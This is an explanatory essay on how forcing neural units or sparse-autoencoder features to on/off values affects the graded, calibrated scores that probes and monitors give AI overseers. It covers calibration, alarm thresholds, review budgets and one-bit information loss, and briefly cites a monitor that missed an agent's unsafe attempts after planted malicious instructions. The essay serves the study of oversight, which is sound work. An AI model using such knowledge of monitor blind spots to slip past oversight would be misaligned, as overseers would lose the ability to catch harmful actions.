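# Does forcing neurons toward on/off values erase the graded uncertainty that overseers need?

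## On/off units, calibrated confidence and what overseers do with it

Neural networks compute with long lists of numbers, and interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. This is easier when a unit is either on or off, because it can then be given a short label, such as "inside a quotation", that anyone can test by looking at the texts that turn the unit on. Several research groups have therefore built or altered networks so that internal units take only two values or stay close to them.

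Companies that run large language models have begun to read a model's internals while it works, to catch misuse and misbehavior. The overseer who acts on these readings, whether a person or an automated system, usually cares about degree. Scores of 0.95 and 0.55 might both count as "on", but a reviewer with time for only one case should review the 0.95. Two-valued units could erase that difference. How much of it is lost, and whether it can be recovered, depends on which numbers become two-valued.

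### Units, features and probes

A unit here means one number inside a network, such as a neuron's output. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) uses the standard method of multiplying each input by a learned weight, adding the results and a learned constant, and passing the total, *a*, through a fixed curve. When the curve is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the output lies between 0 and 1. Raising *a* from 0 to 3 lifts the output from 0.50 to 0.95, but raising it from 6 to 9 lifts the output only from 0.9975 to 0.9999.

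A unit in that flat stretch is saturated, meaning its output is near the end of its range and barely changes when its input does. Saturation alone loses no information in principle, because exact arithmetic can invert the curve and recover the 6 or the 9. But if the outputs are rounded to two decimals, both become 1.00. Another common curve, the rectifier, outputs zero for a negative total and the total itself otherwise, so a rectifier unit that is "on" can have any positive output.

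Most individual neurons respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often prefer to work with learned features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that represents a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) starts from a version in which an encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. A decoder approximately rebuilds the original activations from the remaining values. A transcoder has the same design but predicts a layer's output from its input, and the term "sparse coder" covers both SAEs and transcoders. Each feature's value also counts as a unit.

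A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to answer a single question. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. Such a probe reduces a whole prompt to one score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that score into a decision.

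### Forcing a unit toward two values

The blunt way to make a unit on/off is a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if *a* exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. This works on a finished network but interferes with training, which relies on gradients. These are slopes that show how the error would change if each weight moved a little. Bengio and colleagues point out that gradients can never flow through a hard threshold, because it is flat everywhere except at the jump.

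One way around this is to start training with a smooth function and gradually sharpen it into a step. Dividing *a* by a "temperature" before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper as the temperature shrinks. For *a* = 0.5, the output is 0.62 at temperature 1, 0.993 at 0.1, and practically 1 at 0.01. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to small language models in which most weights are zero. They started with each unit's ordinary continuous output and blended in an increasingly steep sigmoid until only a step remained. The temperature fell as the fifth power of the fraction of training left, so it was about 0.03 halfway through. To choose each unit's two output values, which need not be 0 and 1, they tried cut points a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through its observed range, took the average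 activation on either side as the two values, and started from whichever choice hurt performance least.

The other way, the straight-through estimator, keeps the step when the network runs, so the unit outputs one of its two values, but uses the slope of a smoother function when training sends gradients backwards. The simplest version passes the gradient as though the threshold were not there, while Quirke and colleagues use the slope of a sigmoid. Either way, the gradient is biased, meaning wrong on average and not just noisy, yet networks often learn from it anyway. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that some authors use the name for the simplest version and others for an estimator derived for units that fire at random with a known probability.

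With all of these methods, the total *a* still exists as a continuous number just before the threshold, but binarization changes the information available to anything downstream.

### Binarizing a model, binarizing a reading, rounding

People use "binarized" both for changes to a model's computation and for processing applied to its values afterward. When Gao and colleagues put a step function inside a model, every later layer has to work with two-valued inputs, and the model's behavior can change. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which scores SAE features against human labels, converts feature values to on or off before matching them to concepts, without changing the underlying model. An alarm threshold on a probe also leaves the model unchanged, and overseers can still log the graded score.

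A binary sparse coder can binarize a model's computation or only a reading of it, depending on how it is used. Quirke and colleagues patch theirs into a language model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become, so the on/off features are part of the computation. If the same coder ran alongside the model only to monitor it, it would binarize just the reading.

Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits, mostly to save memory and time. The common scheme maps each 32-bit number to one of a set of evenly spaced levels. Eight bits give 256 levels, so a unit can still be half on. In *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Ferianc, Maji and colleagues (2021) describe this scheme and report little damage to uncertainty estimates at eight bits and somewhat below, though some of their networks collapsed at three or four. Rounding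 becomes binarization only at one bit, so good results at eight bits are only weak evidence that on/off units preserve uncertainty.

### Why researchers want switches

The argument for on/off units is about what counts as a complete explanation. Suppose a feature fires whenever a Python list is open, sometimes at strength 2 and sometimes at strength 9. Showing that it fires if and only if a list is open doesn't explain why the strength varies. Gao and colleagues hold that a complete explanation must either account for the strength or claim that it doesn't matter. The second claim can be tested by swapping one "on" value for another, or by replacing all of them with one constant. If the strength doesn't matter, the model's performance should stay the same.

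Quirke and colleagues add a more suspicious version of the argument. Many SAE features make sense only when they fire strongly, and researchers tend to judge them by their strongest examples. One feature they examined fires inside documentation strings in code across the top seven tenths of its range, while its weaker activations turn up in all sorts of text. Their worry is that a sparse autoencoder can look readable while packing uninterpretable information into the exact strengths. Force every feature to 0 or 1 and that hiding place disappears. (Whether the information then goes somewhere worse is an experimental matter.)

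However, the documentation-string feature also gives overseers a reason to keep graded values. If strong firing means "documentation string" and weak firing means "could be anything", then the strength shows how far to trust the label.

A unit's strength does not always represent confidence, either. In one of the circuits that Gao and colleagues traced, a unit counts how deeply text is nested in lists, with three meaningful values for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Restricting the unit to two values would lose the count, but it would not directly harm any estimate of how likely something is. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* argues that the metric should penalize such units, because a feature that stores several meanings at several strengths has not separated them properly. That position is coherent, but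 the human labels in that evaluation are yes-or-no, so a feature could not earn credit for tracking degree faithfully.

### Calibration, ranking and why they come apart

A score is calibrated when it matches how often the predicted event happens. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, write the condition for a yes-or-no question as P(Y = + | f(X) = s) = s, which means that among all cases that receive score *s*, a fraction *s* should turn out positive. Their oldest example is a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. Of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain at 40 to 49 percent, 8 (53 percent) were followed by rain, so those forecasts were slightly too low. No single forecast could have revealed this, because calibration is measured over many cases.

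Expected calibration error (ECE) turns such a table into one number. Sort cases into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. Here is an invented monitor that scored 100 agent actions for harm:

| Score range | Cases | Average score | Actually harmful | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
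|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 50 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.12. (For questions with many possible answers, researchers often compute ECE only on the model's top answer, comparing its confidence with its accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that this is a much weaker test.)

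The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between each case's stated probability and its outcome (1 or 0), so 0 is perfect. If every case in the table received its bin's average score, the Brier score would be 0.21. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also gets worse when a monitor lacks resolution, meaning it fails to separate likely cases from unlikely ones. A monitor that scored every action 0.36, the overall rate of harm in the table, would have an ECE of zero but no resolution. Its Brier score would be 0.23, worse than the miscalibrated monitor's 0.21.

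AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The monitor in the table gets 0.71 and the lazy one gets 0.5, the same as random guessing. Dividing every score in the table by ten preserves the order, so AUROC stays at 0.71, but ECE jumps to 0.32. A detector can therefore rank well despite poor calibration, or be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking.

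Real monitors can rank conversations well and still give miscalibrated scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached an average AUROC of 0.916 over six test datasets, but the probes' scores consistently understated the stakes relative to the labels.

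A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 on an agent that read planted malicious instructions. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The sample fell just short of the minimum of 40 positive cases set in advance, but the same problem can arise with any monitor because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those no overseer could use in practice.

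*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a score with only two values is almost trivially calibrated. If the probabilities assigned to "on" and "off" are how often each is right in a dataset, the ECE on that data is zero. A low ECE from a binarized monitor is therefore weak evidence that binarization preserved anything useful.

### What overseers do with degree

Overseers most urgently need graded confidence to decide which actions to review. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that in such cases even a low false-positive rate can swamp human reviewers. If 20 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a detector that catches all 20 with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent will raise about 1,020 alarms. Reviewers who can read 100 of them, and who know only that each alarm is "on", will find about two of the harmful actions.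 If the alarms carry scores and the harmful ones tend to score higher, reviewers will find more by reading the 100 highest-scoring alarms.

Automated review works the same way. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on one probe's score. They trust the probe when the score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model that costs far more to run. Sending about 8 percent of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either achieved alone, though with wide error bars. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) proposes a lenient threshold that sends an agent's next action to a reviewer and a strict one that halts the agent. A single on/off output cannot support either arrangement because it has no intermediate values.

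Overseers also need to move thresholds when the losses from false alarms and misses change. With calibrated scores, they can calculate the new threshold using a rule from Silva Filho and colleagues, which is to act when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. The threshold is 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, and 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. With uncalibrated scores, someone has to find the new threshold by trying values on labeled examples, which can be scarce. Gao calculates that certifying any threshold at a 5 percent false-alarm rate with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases.

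Graded outputs also let overseers combine weak signals. Suppose 1 action in 100 is harmful, and three independent monitors each report a signal that is five times as likely when an action is harmful as when it isn't. One signal raises the probability of harm to about 5 percent. All three together multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability to 56 percent. If each monitor outputs "on" only above 50 percent, all three stay off and the overseer gets no warning. Real monitors share blind spots, so they aren't fully independent, but combining them does help in practice. McKenzie and colleagues averaged their probe's score with a language model's score on uncertain cases, and for most pairings the combination ranked cases better than the probe alone. Averaging requires the two scores to be on comparable scales. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration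 metrics*, lists combining the outputs of several systems among the main reasons to care about calibration.

### Misreporting and erasing

Two kinds of damage could spoil these uses. One is misreporting, as in the table above, where the monitor put 0.90 on actions that were harmful 70 percent of the time. Overseers can correct this by recalibrating the scores. They learn from labeled cases that 0.10 should be 0.20, 0.50 should be 0.40 and 0.90 should be 0.70, then apply that map to every later score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) in effect defines calibration by this correction, calling scores calibrated when no transformation of them would lower the expected cost of the decisions.

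A threshold at 0.67 that keeps only on or off gives the same output for actions that were harmful 40 percent of the time and actions that were harmful 20 percent of the time. Recalibration can assign "off" the correct average probability of harm (22 harmful actions in 80, or 0.275), but it can't separate the two groups, because it gives every "off" action the same value. If an overseer's tradeoffs now justify stopping any action with a probability of harm above 0.33, the overseer can't pick out the 30 actions in the 40 percent group. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) makes the general point that calibration controls the average within a group that shares a score, but not the differences among the group's members.

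The question is how much of the harm from on/off units is misreporting, which a modest amount of labeled data can repair, and how much is erasure. The answer may differ for the unit and the overseer, because a difference that one unit has erased may survive in that unit's continuous total before its threshold is applied, or be spread across many other units. An overseer who can read those still has access to it.

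## What a threshold must lose, in theory

Applying the threshold to a unit's continuous total gives its on/off output, but the total can't be recovered from that output because many totals produce the same one. Most of the theory of what binarization loses follows from this asymmetry.

Suppose a unit's input determines the true probability that a case is harmful, and that this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across all cases, so half of them are harmful. The unit outputs 1 when the probability exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In real monitoring, a much smaller share of cases is harmful, but the uniform distribution simplifies the arithmetic.

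### Processing cannot add evidence

The data-processing inequality is the general form of the asymmetry. If an output B depends on an outcome Y only through an intermediate number A, then I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; A), where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The two sides are equal only if B retains all of A's information about Y.

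In the example, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a case is harmful. The full probability removes 0.279 bits of it, and the on/off output removes 0.189 bits, about two thirds as much. No later layer or recalibration that receives only the on/off output can recover the lost 0.09 bits.

A count of bits doesn't show whether the missing information would have changed anyone's decision. The statistician David Blackwell's ordering of experiments compares signals by how useful they are for making decisions. One signal is a "garbling" of a second if someone could produce it from the second alone, perhaps using random numbers. Blackwell's theorem, as *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) presents it, says that the first signal is a garbling of the second exactly when no decision maker, whatever their losses, would do better with the first. For yes-or-no outcomes, Blackwell's *Equivalent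 Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses.

A thresholded unit's bit is a garbling of its total, so no overseer can do better by seeing only the bit. Some overseers lose nothing, though, and the threshold determines which ones. The unit that fires above 0.9 carries only 0.078 bits about the outcome, less than half as much as the unit that fires above 0.5. But an overseer who considers a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss should act only when the probability of harm is above 0.9, which is exactly when the first unit fires. When the second unit fires, the probability of harm averages 0.75, so this overseer never acts on it and gains nothing from having it. Neither unit is a garbling of the other, and *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* notes that more than the amount of information matters in this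 ordering.

Both results assume a reader with unlimited time and skill. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create usable information for readers with limited time and skill, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) notes that a fixed transformation can make hidden structure explicit for a limited observer, even though it adds no information in the absolute sense. For example, a probe's score contains nothing that was absent from the thousands of activations it is computed from, but no person could read those activations directly. This argument only weakly supports thresholding a single number, since reading "0.95" takes no more skill than reading "on". It is stronger for a whole dictionary of features, where a reviewer may absorb a list of active labels faster than a list of labels with strengths.

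### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates misreporting from erasure. Write F for the reported probability and Y for the outcome, 1 or 0. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) reaches the standard split in two steps, first grouping cases by the probability they received and then applying the law of total variance:

Brier score = E[(F − E[Y | F])²] − Var(E[Y | F]) + Var(Y)

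The first term is calibration error, the average squared gap between the reported probability and how often the event happened among cases with that report. The second is resolution, the variance of those observed frequencies from group to group, which lowers the score. The third is base uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is. Here is the split for the example:

| What the overseer sees | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
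|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full probability | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Raw bit, read as 0 or 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bit relabelled 0.25 or 0.75 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Cases that turn the unit on have probabilities from 0.5 to 1, averaging 0.75. Reading the output as a probability of 1 overstates that average by 0.25, for a squared error of 0.0625. For cases that leave the unit off, reading the output as 0 understates the average by the same amount. Read as a probability, the raw bit scores 0.25, no better than assigning every case a probability of 0.5.

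Relabelling the outputs as 0.75 and 0.25 removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.1875. So of the 0.083 that binarization added to the score, 0.0625 was calibration error and the remaining 0.021 came from erased information about uncertainty.

The erased part has an exact formula. Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that when one forecast is a function of another, its resolution is lower by the average divergence between the two forecasts' recalibrated probabilities. This holds for every strictly proper score, meaning any score that a forecaster optimizes only by reporting the true probabilities. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared distance between each case's probability and its group's average. Probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a mean squared distance of 0.021 from their average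 of 0.75, which matches the table.

The three-to-one ratio of misreporting to erasure is specific to this example. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, the error from misreporting with the raw bit would be much larger (0.2025), and the loss from erasure would be almost zero (0.0008) because the probabilities would vary so little.

Bröcker also warns that the ordering applies to resolution, not to the whole score. A graded output that reported a tenth of the true probability would have a Brier score of 0.437, far worse than the relabelled bit's 0.1875. Multiplying the output by ten would lower the score to 0.167, which no relabelling of the bit can reach.

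Continuous scores can erase differences too. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies grouping loss, the loss that arises when cases with different true probabilities receive the same score. The 0.021 above is a grouping loss. It is easy to calculate when the true probabilities are known, but nobody observes them in practice, so the paper develops an estimator. Using this estimator, the paper reports grouping loss in modern vision and language networks, notably on data that differed from the training data. The loss from a threshold therefore adds to any loss from cases the network had already merged.

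Repairing calibration can erase information. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, tested histogram binning, which sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin. Across seven image classifiers on a ten-class dataset, binning each class separately cut the average calibration error from 0.063 to 0.009, the lowest of the methods compared (all Brier figures here are multiplied by 100). But resolution fell from 8.28 to 7.18, and the Brier score worsened from 0.78 to 1.83. Accuracy dropped from 95 to 89 percent, and from 78 to 48 percent on a dataset with 100 classes. A smoothed version of isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the scores instead of merging them into fixed bins, reduced the calibration error less but kept the resolution and had the best Brier score.

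### The cost depends on the decision

The erased 0.021 is an average over overseers with very different tradeoffs, so the loss for any one of them may be larger. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score is equivalent to the average regret over every possible ratio of the two error costs, with all ratios counted equally. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, reaches a similar result using the Youden index, the share of harmful cases a threshold catches minus the share of harmless cases it flags. For a calibrated forecast, the fraction of base uncertainty it removes equals the average Youden index over action thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. That fraction is a third for the full probability and a quarter for the relabelled bit. Baranovski points out that this average gives a 90 percent threshold as much weight as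 a 5 percent one, even for someone who uses only one of them.

Working the example through for particular overseers gives a less even picture. Let a false alarm cost *c* and a miss cost 1 − *c*, so that the overseer should act above a probability of *c*:

| How bad a false alarm is | Act above | Average loss with the full probability | With the bit | With no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a miss | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
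| 1.5 times as bad | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 3 times as bad | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 9 times as bad | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

An overseer who weighs false alarms and misses equally loses nothing, since the unit's threshold is already the right one. If false alarms are three times as bad as misses, the bit is worthless, because even when it is on, the average probability of harm is only 0.75, and the overseer has no reason to act. The bit is also worthless if misses are three times as bad, so it helps only overseers whose action threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

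A threshold also makes review less effective when the reviewer can read only a fixed number of cases. Suppose the unit flags 500 of 1,000 cases, and 75 percent of those are harmful. A reviewer with time for 100 of the flagged cases finds about 75 harmful ones. With the full probabilities, the reviewer could read the 100 cases most likely to be harmful and find about 95.

Raising the unit's threshold to 0.9 would also give 95, but only for that budget. If the reviewer later had time for 200 cases, they would have to pick the second hundred at random from the unflagged cases, for a total of about 140, while the full ranking would give 180. So a bit can serve one known decision perfectly, but the loss of graded values hurts when budgets or priorities change after the threshold is set.

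### Soft saturation is reversible until rounding

Unlike a step function, a saturated sigmoid loses no information until a computer rounds its output. If a unit multiplies the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by ten and then applies the sigmoid, a case with a true probability of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41 and produces an output of 0.983. Read as a probability, that output greatly overstates the risk, but recalibration can map it back to 0.6.

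Many language models, however, run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Just below 1, neighboring bfloat16 values are 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) apart, so anything above 1 − 2⁻⁹ (about 0.998) rounds to exactly 1. The unit's output passes that point when ten times the log-odds exceeds ln 511 (about 6.24), which corresponds to a true probability of about 0.651. The output for every case above that probability is therefore rounded to exactly 1, and recalibration cannot separate those cases.

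In the uniform example, this rounding raises the best Brier score that recalibration can reach by only about 0.0035, a sixth of the increase from the hard threshold. But it merges the cases a reviewer most wants to rank. If a reviewer can read only a tenth of all cases and picks them from those rounded to 1, about 83 percent will be harmful, compared with 75 percent using the bit and 95 percent using the unrounded values.

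Rounding loses much less information about low probabilities, because floating-point formats space their values more finely near 0. A case with a true probability of 0.01 produces an output of about 10⁻²⁰, which bfloat16 stores to within half a percent. Inverting the curve then recovers 0.01 almost exactly, and outputs become too small for the format to represent only below a true probability of about 0.0002. The same unit can therefore lose all gradation among the cases it flags as harmful while keeping it among the cases it clears. Storing the total before the sigmoid avoids the problem at both ends, and so does computing the probability of *no* harm separately and storing both probabilities.

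The amount of damage depends on the sigmoid's steepness and the number format. Without the tenfold gain, bfloat16 rounds only probabilities above 99.8 percent to 1. With the gain but in 32-bit arithmetic, the cutoff for rounding to 1 rises from 65 to about 85 percent. At a gain of 100, equivalent to a sigmoid temperature of 0.01, bfloat16 turns everything above about 52 percent into 1 and everything below roughly 29 percent into 0. Training that gradually sharpens a sigmoid therefore approaches the hard threshold well before the temperature reaches zero. These figures assume that the unit's total tracks the log-odds exactly and that rounding is the only disturbance. Any noise added after the sigmoid also makes values on the flat parts of the curve harder to tell apart.

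### One bit from a noisy reading

In the cases so far, each input determines the probability of harm exactly. But a single reading often provides very little evidence, so an overseer has to accumulate it over many conversations or many steps of one agent's work. Signal-processing engineers have long had a formula for how much is lost in such cases by keeping only one bit per reading.

Let a unit's total be *x* = *θ* + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. In ordinary conditions *θ* is 0, and when something is wrong it is slightly higher. How fast evidence accumulates depends on the Fisher information, which here is the square of the change in the average reading per unit change in *θ*, divided by the variance of one reading. Halving the Fisher information doubles the number of independent readings the overseer needs.

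For the full reading, the average moves one for one with *θ* and the variance is 1, so the ratio is 1. Now let the unit report only whether *x* exceeds a threshold *τ*. It fires with probability 1 − Φ(*τ* − *θ*), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. A small rise in *θ* raises the firing rate by φ(*τ*) times that rise, where φ(*τ*) is the height of the curve at the threshold. An on/off output that fires with probability *q* has variance *q*(1 − *q*), which here is Φ(*τ*)(1 − Φ(*τ*)). The bit therefore retains this share of the information:

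φ(*τ*)² / [Φ(*τ*)(1 − Φ(*τ*))]

With the threshold at the center of the noise, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, so the share is 2/π, or 64 percent. Stein, Kürzl and colleagues (2014), in *Asymptotic Parameter Tracking Performance with Measurement Data of 1-bit Resolution*, derive the same limit for a radio receiver that records only the sign of each sample, and engineers know it as the two-decibel loss. The formula for other thresholds is a special case of one that Wang, Zhu and Xu (2018), in *Asymptotically Optimal One-Bit Quantizer Design for Weak-signal Detection in Generalized Gaussian Noise*, use to choose thresholds for networks of sensors. Earlier work that they cite proved the centered threshold optimal for Gaussian noise. Moving away from the center is expensive:

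| Threshold, in standard deviations | How often noise alone fires the unit | Information retained | Bits needed to match 100 full readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 228 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 13% | about 760 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

Detectors set to fire rarely, to spare reviewers false alarms, belong in the lower rows. A threshold at three standard deviations may be sensible for catching a single blatant case, but it is very poor at detecting a slight drift in a model's behavior across thousands of conversations. An overseer who logs only the alarms needs almost seventy times as many cases to detect the drift as one who logs the totals. The same applies to on/off features in a sparse dictionary, which are off most of the time by design.

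The result depends most on the assumption that the shift is small compared with the noise. If harmful cases move the total by six standard deviations, a threshold at three misses about one in 740 of them and raises false alarms at the same rate, so the bit loses very little. Koch and Lapidoth (2012), in *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better*, prove a related result about sending messages through Gaussian noise with very little power. A high threshold can avoid the two-decibel loss completely, but only if the signal is absent most of the time and very large when it appears, and the threshold must rise without limit as power falls. When they cap the size of the signal, the loss returns. Nobody chooses a monitor's inputs the way their sender chooses signals, but a rarely firing unit still suits evidence that arrives in rare, large jumps and wastes evidence that is weak and constant.

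How much information a bit keeps also depends on the shape of the noise. The formula of Wang and colleagues also covers Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. With Laplace noise, a centered bit keeps *all* the information about a small shift, but a bit that fires from noise 2.3 percent of the time keeps only about 2 percent, compared with 13 percent in the Gaussian case.

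The formula also assumes a single batch of independent readings. Stein and colleagues find that a centered bit retains a larger share when the receiver tracks a slowly changing quantity using a model of how it changes. The share rises from 2/π to the square root of 2/π, about 80 percent.

### When many on/off units keep degree

A model has thousands of units, and several can respond to the same evidence. If three units that fire above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 replace the single unit in the uniform example, the number of units that are on sorts the cases into four groups instead of two. In general, *K* evenly spaced thresholds leave a Brier score of 1/6 + 1/(12(*K* + 1)²) after relabelling, so the erased part is inversely proportional to the square of the number of groups. The score is 0.172 with three units and 0.168 with seven, compared with 0.167 for the full probability. The reviewer's results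 recover almost as well, since the highest group is 87.5 percent harmful with three units and 94 percent harmful with seven.

Copies with the same threshold add nothing, because they all switch together. Noise can rescue them. Give each copy its own random disturbance, drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and added to the probability before the comparison with 0.5. Each copy then fires with a chance equal to the true probability, and the fraction of copies that are on becomes an estimate of it. The best Brier score with *N* such copies is 1/6 + 1/(6(*N* + 2)):

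| Number of units | Evenly spaced thresholds | Identical copies | Copies with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.172 | 0.1875 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.168 | 0.1875 | 0.185 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.1875 | 0.168 |

Noise makes a single unit worse, makes no difference with six copies, and helps with more than six. Spreading the thresholds is much more efficient, since seven units with well-placed thresholds do about as well as a hundred noisy copies. The noise also has to be independent across copies. If every copy gets the same noise, a hundred copies score 0.222, the same as one.

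Sensor engineers rely on both effects. In *Signal Recovery From 1-Bit Quantized Noisy Samples via Adaptive Thresholding*, Khobahi and Soltanalian (2018) simulate networks in which each sensor sends one bit per reading to a central computer. They note that most work on a related recovery problem compares the signal only with zero, which makes its size impossible to recover, much as identical copies do here. Their central computer instead sets the sensors' thresholds at random around its latest estimate of the signal, and the error falls as the number of sensors grows.

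Khobahi and Soltanalian also calculate that moderate noise can increase the information in a single bit before further noise reduces it. This can happen only when the threshold is away from the median, because a noiseless bit with its threshold at the median already carries as much information as one bit can. When the threshold is badly placed, noise sometimes pushes a signal over it that would otherwise have gone undetected. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Line Spectrum Estimation and Detection with Few-bit ADCs*, review similar earlier results showing that the loss is minimal when the threshold is close to the true value relative to the noise and substantial otherwise, and that well-tuned noise can help.

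Pooling many bits can nearly eliminate the loss when something other than noise limits detection. *One-Bit Coherent Distributed Radar Detection in Clutter via Velocity-Plane Search* (Xiao, Ramírez and colleagues, 2026) studies radar whose main obstacle is clutter, meaning echoes from the surroundings. If all echoes are weak when they reach the one-bit converter, the converter shrinks target and clutter by the same factor and adds some noise of its own. Combining many samples makes that added noise negligible next to the clutter, so the one-bit radar performs almost as well as an ideal one. A monitor whose main difficulty is harmless text that resembles harmful text could be in a similar position, if it pools many units and their rounding errors are roughly independent.

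All of these remedies assume that the units respond to the same evidence, that the overseer can read the whole group, and that the overseer knows, or can learn from labeled cases, what each pattern of bits implies. An engineer building a sensor network can arrange this. But in a dictionary of on/off features, each unit is supposed to stand for a different concept, and the design does not guarantee that a concept gets several units with staggered thresholds. If a concept gets only one unit, the single-unit figures apply unless other features happen to vary with the same evidence.

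## Where unaltered language models keep their uncertainty

A threshold can only erase gradation that a unit already had. In the examples so far, each unit's total tracked the probability of harm, but a language model's training doesn't require this. Training rewards good predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a network could in principle produce finely graded predictions from neurons that are each nearly on or off. We therefore have to observe real activations to learn whether their sizes reflect confidence.

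### Beliefs about a hidden process

The cleanest evidence comes from toy models, for which researchers can calculate how uncertain a perfect predictor would be. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses training sequences generated by hidden Markov models. Such a process has a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. A predictor sees only the tokens.

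One of their examples cycles through three states. The first always emits 0, the second always emits 1, and the third emits 0 or 1 at random. A predictor that starts with no information gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, the process is twice as likely to have been in the "always 1" state as in the random state. The process has since moved to the next state in the cycle, so the predictor should now put 2/3 on the random state and 1/3 on "always 0". If the next token is 0, the predictor should put 1/2 on "always 0" and 1/2 on "always 1", so the correct belief is graded even though the process is always in exactly one state.

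In general, the belief is a row of probabilities *η*, and seeing token *x* changes it to

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where each entry of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one given state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. The beliefs a perfect predictor can reach in Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, solely to predict the next token. They then recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that the network keeps for each token and that every layer reads and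 adds to. Ordinary linear regression from these numbers to the probabilities of the three states reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

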